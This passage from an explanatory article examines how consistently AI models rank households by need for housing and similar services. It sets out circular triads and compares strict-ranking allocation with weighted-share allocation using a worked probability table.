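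A draw that matched human opinion would also have the same odds whichever candidate was listed first. In the hiring models, and in some models in the kidney study, the odds changed with the order. Part of the variation in the housing rankings came from sampling rather than from differing opinions about who needs a home, because the researchers sampled a different 40 percent of the pairs for each run.

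*Street-Level AI* estimated which questionnaire answers best explained each ranking and found little overlap between runs. Living in a car raised a family's priority in one of Llama's two rankings and lowered it in the other. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences. Caseworkers may well disagree about how much living in a car matters, but the researchers had records only of which households received help. They had no record of how caseworkers divided on each pair, so there was no human split to compare with the models' choices.

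Circular triads are weaker evidence on this point, because human disagreement can produce them too. Suppose three caseworkers rank households A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each caseworker is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that drew each comparison separately from these 2-to-1 splits would produce a circular triad a third of the time, and a model that always gave the majority answer would produce one every time. Asking one randomly chosen caseworker for a complete ranking would avoid the circular triad, but the result would depend on who was chosen.

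### Filling the last places

A service that can measure need reliably still has to decide how to allocate places when there are too few for everyone. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common methods. Under strict ranking, everyone in the neediest category gets a place before anyone in the next. If the remaining places can't cover a whole category, Moon and Guha assume that everyone in it has an equal chance of getting one. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed percentage of the places.

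Suppose 60 households have high need, 120 have medium need and 200 have low need. The weighted method reserves 50, 30 and 20 percent of places for these groups, respectively.

| Places and method | Chance with high need | Chance with medium need | Chance with low need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 places, strict ranking | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 100 places, weighted shares | 83% | 25% | 10% |
| 61 places, strict ranking | 100% | 0.8% | 0% |
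| 61 places, weighted shares | 51% | 15% | 6% |

Under strict ranking, the ratio between groups' chances grows as places become scarcer. With 100 places, a household with high need is three times as likely to get one as a household with medium need, and with 61 places it is 120 times as likely. Moon and Guha show that this ratio can grow without limit, and they argue that this can make people feel the system is more unequal. Weighted shares keep the ratio constant, but with 61 places they would leave about half of the households with high need without housing, even though the service could house them all.

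Fixed shares also make a household's chance depend on how many others are in its category. If the number of households with medium need doubled, each one's chance would halve, even though its need had not changed. Jain and colleagues' weighted lottery avoids this by weighting each person individually, so a longer queue lowers everyone's chances. This lottery makes most sense when the differences in need are small or the evidence is poor.

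For a capped programme, a service should rank households by published criteria of need and put those it can't reasonably separate in the same category. When places run out within a category, it should hold one recorded draw among everyone in it. Each household's chance then depends on the number of places and households, not on how often caseworkers or members of the public would favour it. If a model helps to assess need, the service should test whether its judgements are consistent with each other and between runs before relying on it. Two households whose order changes between runs may not have equal need, so a caseworker should read their files before the service lets a draw decide.
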